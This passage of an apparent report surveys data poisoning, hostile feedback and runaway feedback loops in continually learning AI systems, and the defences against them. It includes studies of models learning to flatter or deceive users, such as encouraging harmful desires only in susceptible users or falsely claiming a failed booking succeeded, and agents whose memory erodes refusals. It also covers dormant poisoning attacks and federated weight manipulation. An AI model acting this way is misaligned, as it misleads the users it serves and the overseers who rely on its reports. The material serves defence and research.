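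The second safeguard checked the model after it had learned, measuring whether a fixed set of 100 harmful answers had become more likely since the start of the session. On Qwen3-8B, it flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, including the 73 that succeeded. Lowering the alarm threshold to suit these sessions did not help. When the researchers checked after every update instead, the detector flagged 80% of the attacks but also 81% of 400 ordinary conversations. It failed because each attack mainly affected one request, and the effect across 100 different requests was too inconsistent to detect.

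The first safeguard caught every attack in the tests, but the researchers had written those attacks in advance, without trying to get past it. A cleverer attacker could choose milder words, though the tests with substitute text suggest that milder words would also teach the adapter less. Before relying on such a screen, a provider would need to know how often it interrupts honest conversations, such as those between security researchers. The screen would also do little against the attack on ratings, where a message may contain only a thumbs-up for code that works.

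## Can bad feedback be removed before the system learns from it?

Screening messages for harmful content, as Feng and colleagues did, does little against dishonest ratings. A provider can also check who sent a rating, how it compares with other people's, whether any evidence supports it, and how learning from it would change the model. Defences based on each of these checks exist, but nearly all of them also reject some honest feedback.

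### Limits on accounts

Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to corrupt Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate, as Bursztein (2018) recounts in *Attacks against machine learning*. He advises providers to keep any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying much of the training data. A provider can cap how many examples it accepts from each user, or give each further example less weight.

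Suppose an account's first rating counts fully, its second counts half, its third a third, and so on. A hundred ratings from one account then count as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2 ordinary ratings. For all 100 ratings to count fully, an attacker would need to submit them from 100 different accounts.

But attackers can buy accounts. Bursztein considers such limits a major reason for the black markets in accounts and internet addresses. Identity checks and paid subscriptions raise the price, but perhaps not by enough. With a cap of five ratings per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 100 ratings, which would cost only $400 at $20 each. Caps reduce the influence of honest experts too. If the maintainer of a little-used library reports 100 bad suggestions, those reports also count as 5.2.

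Provenance records help a provider apply these limits. They show which account sent a piece of feedback, in which session, about which version of the model, and based on what source. The provider can then treat linked accounts as one, discount copies, and trace everything that a bad account contributed. But the records can't establish that feedback is true, because a real programmer can be wrong and a stolen account may have a good history. They also may not identify the culprit. Bursztein describes attackers who promoted innocent people's content to hide their own involvement, so a burst of favourable ratings for a library doesn't prove that its author arranged them.

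### Looking for examples that don't fit

Outlier removal discards examples that look different from the rest. It works best when poisoned examples are few and unusual, but an attacker's thumbs-up looks the same as an ordinary user's.

Nelson and colleagues tried a more direct test, called Reject On Negative Impact, on their spam filter. It measures how training on a candidate email affects the filter's accuracy on other labelled messages, and rejects the email if accuracy falls sharply. They used test sets of 50 emails and training sets of only 20, small enough that a single email can make a visible difference. This defence caught every dictionary email but missed the targeted ones.

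Testing the effect of each rating would be hard with a large language model. One rating among 25 million has too small an effect to measure, and nobody could afford to retrain the model for each one. A provider could test ratings in groups, such as all those from one customer, but it would still need test questions about whatever the attacker was trying to change.

The test questions also have to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied image classifiers that learned ten categories of photo two at a time, without keeping the old photos. The attacker controlled only the photos for the third pair and knew nothing about the model. The more damaging attack applied an effect such as blurring to every photo in one of that pair's categories.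 The classifier could then tell the two categories apart by the effect, without learning what the photos showed.

With one common training method, this corruption reduced final accuracy from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier categories and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the later ones. When a model trained on all ten categories together, the same corruption hardly affected accuracy on the other eight.

Outlier removal would have helped little here because half the batch was corrupt. Checking accuracy on held-out photos would have failed too, because developers normally take those photos from the same batch. A classifier that had only learned to spot blur would still score reasonably well. A provider that tailors a coding assistant to one company could have the same problem if it both trains and tests the assistant on that company's feedback.

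Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a checkpoint before each batch, training on the batch, and measuring how much the model's internal responses change. If they change more than they did for an early batch assumed to be clean, the developer restores the checkpoint and skips the batch. In tests where each batch contained ten of 100 categories, this method caught 80% of attacks that corrupted all ten categories and 60% of attacks that corrupted five.

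The method classified 92.3% of batches correctly for the first kind of attack and 86.2% for the second. Accepting every batch would have been correct 92% of the time, because 92% of the batches were clean. The figures imply that the method wrongly rejected about 7% of clean batches in the first case and 12% in the second. Roughly half of the batches it rejected were therefore clean in the first case, and about two-thirds in the second. A simpler protection is to keep some earlier examples and mix them into each new batch, which counters the attack as long as the stored examples are clean.

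### Checking a claim before learning it

When feedback contains a factual claim, the provider can try to check whether it is true. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, October 2026) tested four checks for a system that learns facts from its users, such as a university assistant keeping up with changing regulations. The tests used three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, each learning through an adapter.

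The stream of claims contained 400 true facts about invented people, such as their birthplaces and professions, which no model could have known. It also contained 171 lies. About half were about invented people, and the rest contradicted real facts that the model already knew. Some experiments added 100 true updates, in which a known fact had changed.

The first check was surprise, measured by how low a probability the current model gives a claim. A claim passed if the average probability of its words was below about 37%. Some recent methods choose what to learn in this way, which avoids teaching a model what it has already learned. A model trained on the claims that passed learned 99–100% of the lies about known facts and 68–86% of those about invented people. Lies about known facts pass because they contradict what the model has learned. For example, a model that has learned that Paris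 is in France gives "Paris is in Italy" a very low probability.

Choosing claims at random was no worse than choosing them by surprise. With either method, about 255 of every 1,000 claims learned were lies, the same share as in the stream. With random choice, the model also absorbed fewer of the lies about known facts, 88.9% compared with 99.5%. Choosing by surprise can save training effort, but it is a poor way to decide which claims to believe.

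The second check compared each claim with the answer the model would have given before any user had taught it anything. It held back any claim that was at least about 400 times less likely, per word or part of a word, than the model's own answer. In the third check, another language model judged whether the claim was true, and was given a sentence from a trusted source if there was one. The table gives results for the smallest of the three models and for phi4, one of the judges.

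| Kind of claim | Held back for conflict with the original model | Rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 76% | 94% |
| Lie about an invented person | 29% | 99.5% |
| True new fact, with a source | 27% | 1% |
| True new fact, without a source | 27% | 100% |
| True update, with a source | About 75% | 70% |
| True update, without a source | About 75% | 96% |

The conflict check held back true updates about as often as lies, because both contradicted what the model had already learned. If a model has learned the name of a town's mayor, a new name contradicts it whether there has been an election or somebody is lying. The check was no better than chance at picking out lies about invented people, because the model had learned nothing about them for a lie to contradict. An attacker with a copy of the model could test lies beforehand and send only those that would pass.

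The judge accepted few lies, but it rejected every true new fact that lacked a source. It also rejected 70% of the updates that had a source, even though its instructions said the source was correct. A stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was similarly cautious. In each run it approved about two of roughly 170 lies and rejected about 198 of 390 true claims, nearly all of them unsourced.

The fourth check was a regression test, which looks for damage to existing abilities. After the model had learned from a group of claims, the test measured its answers on up to 200 unrelated facts and undid the update if they had got worse. Metales and Grabenheinrich intended it as their main safeguard, but it didn't filter out lies. With a simulated judge that was right 60% of the time, lies made up 22.0% of the learned claims with the test and 22.2% without it. The test also reduced the share of new facts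 learned from 60% to 46%. A lie about one fact hardly affects answers about others, and undoing an update discards the true claims along with the false ones.

The best combination used both the conflict check and the judge, but a claim that conflicted with the model's beliefs could skip the judge if a trusted source confirmed it. With phi4 as the judge and sources for half of the claims, the model learned 47% of the updates, compared with 19% using the judge alone. Lies fell from 23 to 9 per 1,000 claims learned. The model still missed 46% of the true new facts.

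This combination depends on attackers being unable to plant sources. In a further test with a simulated judge, the attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts. Lies then rose from 23 to 65 per 1,000 learned claims, more than the 41 for the judge alone.

Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest storing unsourced claims in a memory that the operator can erase, and training on them only after several independent people have confirmed them. Copies of one report would count once. But 20 purchased accounts can look like 20 independent people. Much feedback also isn't a factual claim. For example, no source can confirm that a programmer likes short variable names.

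### Using the released version as a reference

A provider can also accept feedback but restrict what it may change. Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) developed a method of this kind in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*. Their method targets a different attack, in which someone poisons an open model before releasing it. The model behaves safely until a customer trains it further on harmless data, then starts complying with harmful requests.

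The attacker has to make the model look safe at release, so Lee and colleagues use its behaviour at that point as a fixed reference. They record its responses to 50 harmful requests and have the model write a harmless version of each request. For example, a request to install software from an untrusted link might become a request to open the official download page.

During later training, the method previews each update before applying it. It adds a penalty if the update would make the recorded response less likely for the harmful request, or more likely for the harmless version. Suppose the recorded response is a refusal, and an update would reduce its probability on the harmful request from 90% to 60%. In a simplified calculation, the penalty is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, multiplied by a chosen strength. An update that raised the probability to 95% would add no penalty. The method always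 compares the update with the released version, so small changes can't build up unnoticed.

In one test, a poisoned model was trained on mathematics, then medical questions, then code. By the end, it complied with 73.0% of harmful requests without the defence and 1.5% with it. The defended model refused 3.6% of harmless requests. The defence protected agents less completely, reducing their average rate of harmful actions from as much as 93.9% to at most 14.2%.

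The same approach might slow the loss of refusals in a system that learns from its users, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it against hostile feedback. It protects only the kinds of behaviour in the reference, so a reference containing only refusals wouldn't stop a coding assistant from learning to recommend an insecure library. It can also preserve faults in the reference. When the researchers replaced half of the reference examples for one screen-reading agent with harmful ones, its rate of harmful actions rose from 6.4% to 49.1%. And if the released model wrongly refuses something in the reference, the penalty makes it harder for honest users' complaints to correct the refusal.

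### What a guarantee covers

Experiments can test only the attacks that researchers think of. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack can do more than a stated amount of damage if certain assumptions hold. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) work out limits on the damage from attackers who see the model after every update and adapt their attacks.

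Their simplest case is a system that estimates an average by moving its estimate a small fraction of the way towards each new score. Suppose honest scores average 50, attackers send 5% of all scores, and the system accepts only scores within 20 points of the true average. Whatever scores the attackers choose, the expected estimate will settle no more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 point from 50. If attackers send 10%, the error could reach 2 points, and a certificate that assumed 5% would no longer apply.

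For more complicated systems, the proof assigns each possible state of the model a number, which can be thought of as damage stored up for later. If the present harm plus the expected change in stored damage is at most *C* in every state, for every example the attacker may send, then the average harm per update over a long series of updates is also at most *C*, because the changes in stored damage largely cancel out. The researchers look for the numbers that give the lowest *C*.

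Bose and colleagues computed certificates for simple image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and all three attacks they tried did less damage than the certified limits. They also applied the method to a model that predicts how helpful people will find an answer, a common part of preference tuning, but they trained only a linear formula on top of another model's description of the text. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, an article from ServiceNow, where one of the researchers works, suggests uses ranging from fraud detection to training AI systems on human feedback. These uses are still unproven for large neural networks, because the researchers leave deep learning to future work.

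In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study a common family of methods that discourage each new model from moving too far from the last. They prove that none of these methods can guarantee in general that the error will shrink to zero as the system keeps learning if attackers poison a fixed share of the batches and push consistently in one direction, even if each push is limited in size. For example, the running average's error can stay at one point forever, which satisfies a certificate but never reaches zero.

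Hu and Duan's defence guarantees a shrinking limit on the remaining error if the total number of poisoned batches stays fixed while learning continues. It examines each pair of consecutive updates for an abnormal change. If it finds one, it discards both updates, because the check doesn't identify which was bad. The limit on the remaining error is proportional to *K*²/*T*, where *K* is the number of poisoned batches and *T* the total number. With 10 poisoned batches out of 100, *K*²/*T* is 1, and with 10 out of 1,000 it falls to 0.1. But if the attacker keeps poisoning one batch in ten, the guarantee weakens, and *K*²/*T* rises to 10 after 1,000 batches.

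In experiments on image data, the researchers poisoned 10 of 100 batches, and the defence detected every attack. The proof covers only linear models and attackers who change labels. It also assumes that the same underlying rule generates all the honest data, which fits poorly with a system meant to adapt to change.

There is no guarantee against an attack that keeps a steady pace and a consistent direction, such as a few dishonest ratings sent in every training cycle. Hu and Duan explain that such an attack can be statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change in the data.

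### When honest feedback looks like an attack

Suppose a coding assistant receives 100,000 reports in one training cycle, and 1,000 of them come from attackers promoting an insecure library. A filter rejects 90% of the hostile reports and 5% of the honest ones. It removes 900 hostile reports and 4,950 honest ones, leaving 100 hostile and 94,050 honest. The hostile share falls from 1% to about 0.1%, but about 85% of the rejected reports were honest.

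Now suppose 400 of the honest reports warn that the library is insecure. They cover an obscure subject, arrive suddenly and resemble one another, so a filter that looks for coordinated attacks could easily reject 90% of them too, leaving only 40. Hostile reports about the library would still outnumber honest ones by 2.5 to 1, as they did before filtering. The filter's overall error rate on honest reports could still be 5%, because these 400 are a small share of all honest reports.

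A provider would discover this only by measuring error rates separately for each subject and group of users. British programmers correcting date formats, people who write in a less common language, and blind programmers who use screen readers could all lose much more than 5% of their feedback. A stricter filter would probably make this worse. If it rejected 99% of hostile reports and 20% of honest ones, it would let through only 10 hostile reports but discard 19,800 honest ones.

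People could review the rejected reports, but at a minute each, 5,850 reports would take nearly 98 hours. A company that updates its model every five hours would need about 20 reviewers working constantly. Grouping the reports by subject would greatly reduce the work. For instance, 1,260 of them concern the same library, which a security engineer could check once. Review can't resolve disagreements about convention, such as whether 03/04 means March or April. In those cases, the provider could apply a correction only for the users who ask for it, for example through a private adapter, and leave the shared model unchanged.

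## Can the loop go wrong when nobody attacks it?

A provider could reject every dishonest report and still end up with a worse system, because honest data can also mislead. The system may record only what it is set up to detect, its predictions may change the outcomes they are meant to predict, or its users may reward something other than good work.

### Finding crime where the patrols are

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they find there, and the software learns from those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls, in which each ball is a crime record and its colour shows which of two districts it came from. Every day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the district that matches its colour, put the ball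 back, and add another of that colour for each crime they find. A district with more records gets more patrols, which produce more records.

The researchers used figures from Oakland, California. One district started with 609 records and the other with 379, and the researchers estimated that they had 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, respectively. If patrols were proportional to crime, the first district would get 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7% of them.

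In a simplified version, the police divide each round's patrols according to the previous round's records alone. The busier district starts with 61.6% of the records, so it gets the same share of the patrols. A patrol there finds 3.69 crimes on average, compared with 2.82 in the other district, so 67.8% of the new records come from the busier district.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
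| Patrols sent to the busier district | 61.6% | 67.8% | 73.3% | 78.3% | 82.5% | 86.0% | 95.9% |

The crime rates never change and the officers record everything honestly, but the ratio between the districts' records grows by 31% every round. The patrols also converged on the busier district over 1,000 days in the researchers' own simulation, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day.

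Ensign and colleagues also proved that if the urn keeps every ball, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if the rates are as close as 10% and 11%. If both districts start with 100 records, the 11% district would need about three trillion records on average before it got 90% of the patrols. If the police use only the latest round's records, it reaches 90% in about 23 rounds. Forgetting old data helps a system keep up with change, but it also makes this kind of loop much faster.

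If the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on luck. If each district starts with one record, its share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

The correction is to keep a smaller share of the records from places that get more patrols. Suppose the police send 616 of 1,000 patrols to the busier district and find about 2,273 crimes there, while the other 384 patrols find 1,083. The software keeps each record with a probability equal to the *other* district's share of patrols. It keeps 38.4% of the busier district's records, or 873, and 61.6% of the other district's, or 667. The busier district now has 56.7% of the remaining records, which is the correct share. This method discards more than half of the data, but the software could get the same result by keeping every record and giving less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

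Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial system, in simulations lasting a year. The corrected predictions were still noisy but stayed around the right ratio, while the uncorrected ones varied wildly between runs. The correction assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record a crime in either district. If they are stricter in one, the corrected data will still make that district look worse.

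Reports from residents also help, because people can report crimes regardless of where police patrol. If these reports are accurate and count as much as patrol records, the urn model eventually sends 59.9% of patrols to the busier Oakland district, only about three percentage points too many. But residents of some areas may be less willing to call the police, which the model doesn't account for.

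A coding assistant can have the same blind spot. Suppose it shows only suggestions with an estimated chance of acceptance above 25%, and it wrongly gives a useful kind of suggestion a 20% chance. No programmer will see that kind of suggestion, so no feedback can correct the estimate.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

In the urn model, patrols affect the records but not the amount of crime. Some predictions also change the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call these predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

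Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real risk. The bank predicts 10%, and 15% default. It retrains its model and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. It then predicts 17.5%, and 18.75% default. With further retraining, both figures approach 20%. A prediction of 20% is correct (10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20), so retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

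The stable model would pass any test of its average accuracy, but twice as many people default as would have at the lowest rate. If each point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points to the default rate, that rate would go from 22% to 36% to 54% and keep rising until everyone defaulted.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how much the slope of that error can change when the data or the model changes. The loop settles if people's reactions to a new model are weak compared with how sharply the error rises. Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example this factor is 0.5, so the gap to 20% shrinks from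 10 points to 5, then 2.5.

If the condition fails, the system may never settle. A traffic app might predict that a road will be clear and so attract enough drivers to block it. The app then learns to predict a jam, drivers stay away, and the road is clear again. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example that alternates like this forever.

The proof doesn't cover large neural networks, because their training error doesn't have the simple bowl shape that the proof requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by letting the data depend on a network's predictions rather than its weights. The original theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That may not hold for a chatbot, since people may react to it differently after using it for a year.

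A provider might instead look for the model with the lowest error on the data it produces, but this can reward manipulation. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of an event moves partly towards whatever the model predicts. With suitable numbers, the stable model predicts 75% and is correct. A model that predicts 83% raises the true chance to only 77%, so its prediction is too high. Its average squared error is still lower, because the event has become easier to predict.

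### How successful treatment misleads the next model

In hospitals, acting on a prediction can make it false. Suppose 100 intensive-care patients have a dangerous pattern of test results, and 40 would die with ordinary care. A model flags all 100, doctors give them extra treatment, and only 20 die. The hospital's records then show a death rate of 20% for that pattern. A model retrained on these records will rate the pattern half as dangerous, and doctors who trust it may give the extra treatment to fewer of the next 100 patients.

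Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated such a loop with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They retrained a model that predicted deaths, varying how often doctors followed it and how well the treatment worked. They set the alarm so that the model always caught 90% of deaths, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raised no alarm. After one retraining, the model had lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. If the original model raised no alarm for 800 of 1,000 survivors, a 39% loss would reduce that number to 488 and increase false alarms from 200 to 512.

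The damage can spread between models, which Vaid calls "a model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. Using a model's predictions to prevent kidney injury also prevents some deaths, which changes the data for a model that predicts deaths. A mortality model built after the kidney model had been in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the two ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

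Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating the models that worked in every case. They recommend recording which patients' care a prediction affected, because most proposed remedies need that information. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) adds that developers should simulate their update plan at each hospital before using it. This advice is sensible because the results varied widely and a hospital rarely knows in advance how closely its doctors will follow a model.

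### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of user approval helping to make a model too flattering. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

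The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Before release, OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, so the testers' impressions were all it had to weigh against the good results. It released the model because users had reacted well, and later called this "the wrong call".

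Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of both this A/B test and the training signal, so the test was weaker evidence than it looked, as was Cursor's A/B test of Composer.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

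In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the second, on May 2, it disclosed the new reward signal and the testers' doubts. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new models early, and block a release over bad behaviour even if its metrics looked good. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

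GPT-4o did not learn between updates, so this was only one pass through a slow feedback loop. A system that updated every five hours could have made about nine more updates from the same signal between Friday and Sunday.

### Learning which users to mislead

A model trained on user ratings can also learn to behave badly toward only a few of its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. Some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rated it highly for encouraging them, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the model learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else sound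 advice.

Encouraging only the susceptible users earns the model the most reward, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%. This strategy is also hard to detect. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would see about two with susceptible users, and the model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Unlike someone who poisons the data, these users can change the model without meaning to.

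Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first, mixing in examples of safe behaviour, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The second used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in a setting where the chatbot booked travel, it replaced one fault with another. The chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, whereas without the filter it had learned to tell them that a failed booking had succeeded.

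The experiments used only simulated users, whose descriptions often made the susceptible ones easy to recognise. The targeting still appeared when the descriptions didn't say these users were gullible, and harmful behaviour also increased in other models with up to 27 billion weights. The results don't show how often this happens in real products, but they show that a low average rate of bad answers is weak evidence that a model treats everyone well.

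### Real feedback may teach very little

Liu and colleagues, who found praise to be an unreliable sign of quality, also tested what models learn from real chat logs. They trained two models, Vicuna and Mistral, each with seven billion weights, to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those that users had complained about. After training on logs from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, Vicuna scored the same as before on a set of short questions, but its score on longer and harder ones fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral improved on the short questions and hardly changed on the hard ones.

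The content of a complaint wasn't reliably useful either. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write new answers to requests from another collection of everyday conversations, then trained Mistral on those answers. On the hard questions, Mistral scored 31.8 when trained on answers that took users' complaints into account, and 56.2 when trained on fresh answers to randomly chosen requests. On the short questions, it did slightly better with the answers based on complaints. The researchers suggest that the hard questions already state clearly what the user wants, so training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it follow instructions less closely.

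### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent can also change itself by storing notes on past tasks, writing new tools or reorganising how it works. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such changes "misevolution" when they lead to unintended and harmful results. They tested how agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after self-improvement.

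| What changed | Refused harmful requests, before and after | Complied successfully, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, after three rounds of ordinary coding tasks | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow, after 20 rounds of optimisation | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The two agents used different models, so results can be compared within a row but not between rows. Although the optimised workflow looked safe, it tended to choose the most detailed of the three answers it wrote to each request. For a harmful request, this could be a working malicious program instead of a harmless imitation.

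The researchers also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The test was small, with ten questions every ten rounds, but it suggests that one bad lesson in memory can matter more than a gradual trend.

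Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

*SEABench* (2026) criticises this study for comparing overall failure rates without showing that self-improvement caused particular failures. Later experiments provide some of that evidence. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe answers became much less common when researchers removed the agent's memory, which suggests that the memory was causing many of them. However, the researchers had constructed that memory themselves.

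*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests conditions closer to natural use. Agents in a simulated household stored experiences only from harmless tasks, and researchers tested the agents' safety every 20 steps. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

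*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) found a similar decline in groups of agents that learned only from one another. Updating the agents' weights by reinforcement learning steadily made them less safe. When agents learned through memory instead, their resistance to harmful requests declined more slowly, but their truthfulness declined faster. These studies found the same general problem as the 2025 experiments in different settings, though they aren't exact replications.

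Harmful changes do not always last. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports matched experiments on agents that edit themselves, in which the rule for selecting the next version determined whether a failure remained active. If this finding holds, operators may be able to limit the damage by making safety a condition of selection, as well as by trying to prevent bad edits.

### When loops are harmless, and how to break them

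Retraining often makes a system better. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Researchers trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on data from the next six years, with and without retraining. They measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home. Without retraining, the model did this 87.5% of the time, compared with 89.3% when it was retrained every six months. Retraining every three months brought no further gain.

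This doesn't contradict Vaid and colleagues, because the predictions in this simulation presumably never influenced the decisions in the data. A provider can therefore expect retraining to help when the world changes for reasons unrelated to its system, but should be more cautious when the system is causing the change.

Choosing some cases at random can break a loop caused by selective observation. In the urn model, the police learn the correct crime rates if they choose each day's district at random. They could also send 90% of patrols wherever the software suggests, choose the other 10% at random, and estimate the rates from the random patrols alone. A lender could approve a few applicants whom its model would reject, and a coding assistant could sometimes show a suggestion that is predicted to fail.

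Exploration can be slow and expensive. If patrols find crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the police need about 7,500 random visits to each before the difference is twice its standard error. At 50 visits to each per month, that would take more than 12 years. But confusing 10% with 11% does little harm if the police divide their patrols in proportion to the estimates, and larger differences, which matter more, show up much sooner.

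When predictions change outcomes, a provider can learn from people the system doesn't affect. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, in one setting, a model that predicts what would happen without the system stays the same when retrained. A doctor can use such a model to estimate what will probably happen to a patient who gets only ordinary care, though it may not have the lowest error once people act on its predictions.

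Keeping such a group can be unethical. In the intensive-care example, extra treatment cut deaths from 40% to 20%. If the hospital withheld alerts for 50 high-risk patients to keep its data clean, about ten more of them would die. The hospital might instead use data from hospitals that haven't installed the model yet. Removing treated patients from the training data wouldn't work well, because most of those left would be patients the model had rated low-risk.

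Neither remedy fixes a bad training signal. A random sample of users who enjoy flattery will still reward it, and OpenAI's A/B test already compared users who had received the update with users who hadn't. The provider needs a measure that doesn't depend on the user's approval, such as an expert's view of the advice or a security check of the code. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs from the same kinds of conversation the model trained on, because general test questions may never trigger the behaviour it has learned.

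## How data flows and network layout change what must be assessed

An expert review or security check can stop a harmful update only if the reviewer sees the data or the new version before users receive it. Whether that is possible depends on where the data comes from, where the training happens and where that version goes.

### One alarm in five layouts

Suppose 200 hospitals use an alarm that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating. If nurses keep dismissing the alarm for a certain pattern of readings, it becomes less likely to sound for that pattern. At one hospital, a loose sensor produces readings that look like a dangerous drop in blood oxygen. The nurses dismiss 100 false alarms in a month, and the system learns to treat the pattern as harmless.

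The vendor could use this learning method in at least five layouts. It could train one central model on dismissals from every hospital, or a separate model for each site. It could also use federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the shared model on its own records and sends the vendor only the changes to the weights. The vendor's server then combines these changes, usually by averaging them, to update the shared model. In a fourth layout, the alarm learns separately on each bedside monitor, and no data leaves the device. In a fifth, the weights stay fixed and the alarm reads from a shared memory, to which every ward adds notes such as "this pattern is usually a loose sensor".

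| Layout | Where untrusted data enters | Who can inspect it | How far one bad input spreads | Versions an assessor faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central model | Feedback from all sites | The vendor | Every site, though other sites' data may dilute it | One per update |
| Model per site | Feedback from one site | That site, and the vendor if it has access | One site, with little dilution | One per site per update |
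| Federated learning | Local records, and the weight changes that sites send | Each site sees its own records; the vendor sees the weight changes, or only their total | Every site, through the shared model | One per round, plus any local versions |
| Learning on one device | That device's readings and its users' reactions | Usually only the device's owner | One device | One per device, changing constantly |
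| Shared memory | Anything that software or people can add to the store | Whoever runs the store | Every user whose request retrieves it | One model, but a new memory after every addition |

If each hospital records 200 dismissals a month, the loose sensor accounts for 0.25% of the central model's data but half of the data at its own hospital. Separate models therefore protect the other 199 hospitals but make a serious error at this one much more likely. Deliberate attacks involve the same trade-off.

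Dilution gives less protection in a shared memory. One inaccurate note can change a decision if the software retrieves it for that decision, even if the memory contains thousands of accurate notes on other subjects.

The number of versions also limits what an assessor can test. With monthly updates, 200 separate models produce 2,400 versions a year. If the alarm learns on each of 10,000 monitors, the assessor can realistically test only the learning procedure and a sample of devices. If 1% of the monitors have learned something dangerous, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the problem affects only one monitor in 10,000, the sample would probably miss it.

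### Poisoning a federated model

A hostile participant in federated learning can corrupt its own records and then train on them normally, or skip training and write the weight changes itself. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) calls these data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning gives the attacker more control, because the changes don't have to be ones real training could produce.

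Plain averaging offers no protection against a participant that sends whatever updates it likes. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a result that no linear combination of updates, including any weighted average, can tolerate even one such participant. Suppose nine hospitals each send a change of +1 for one model weight, and a tenth wants the average to be −5. It can send −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. If the server used the median instead, the result would still be +1.

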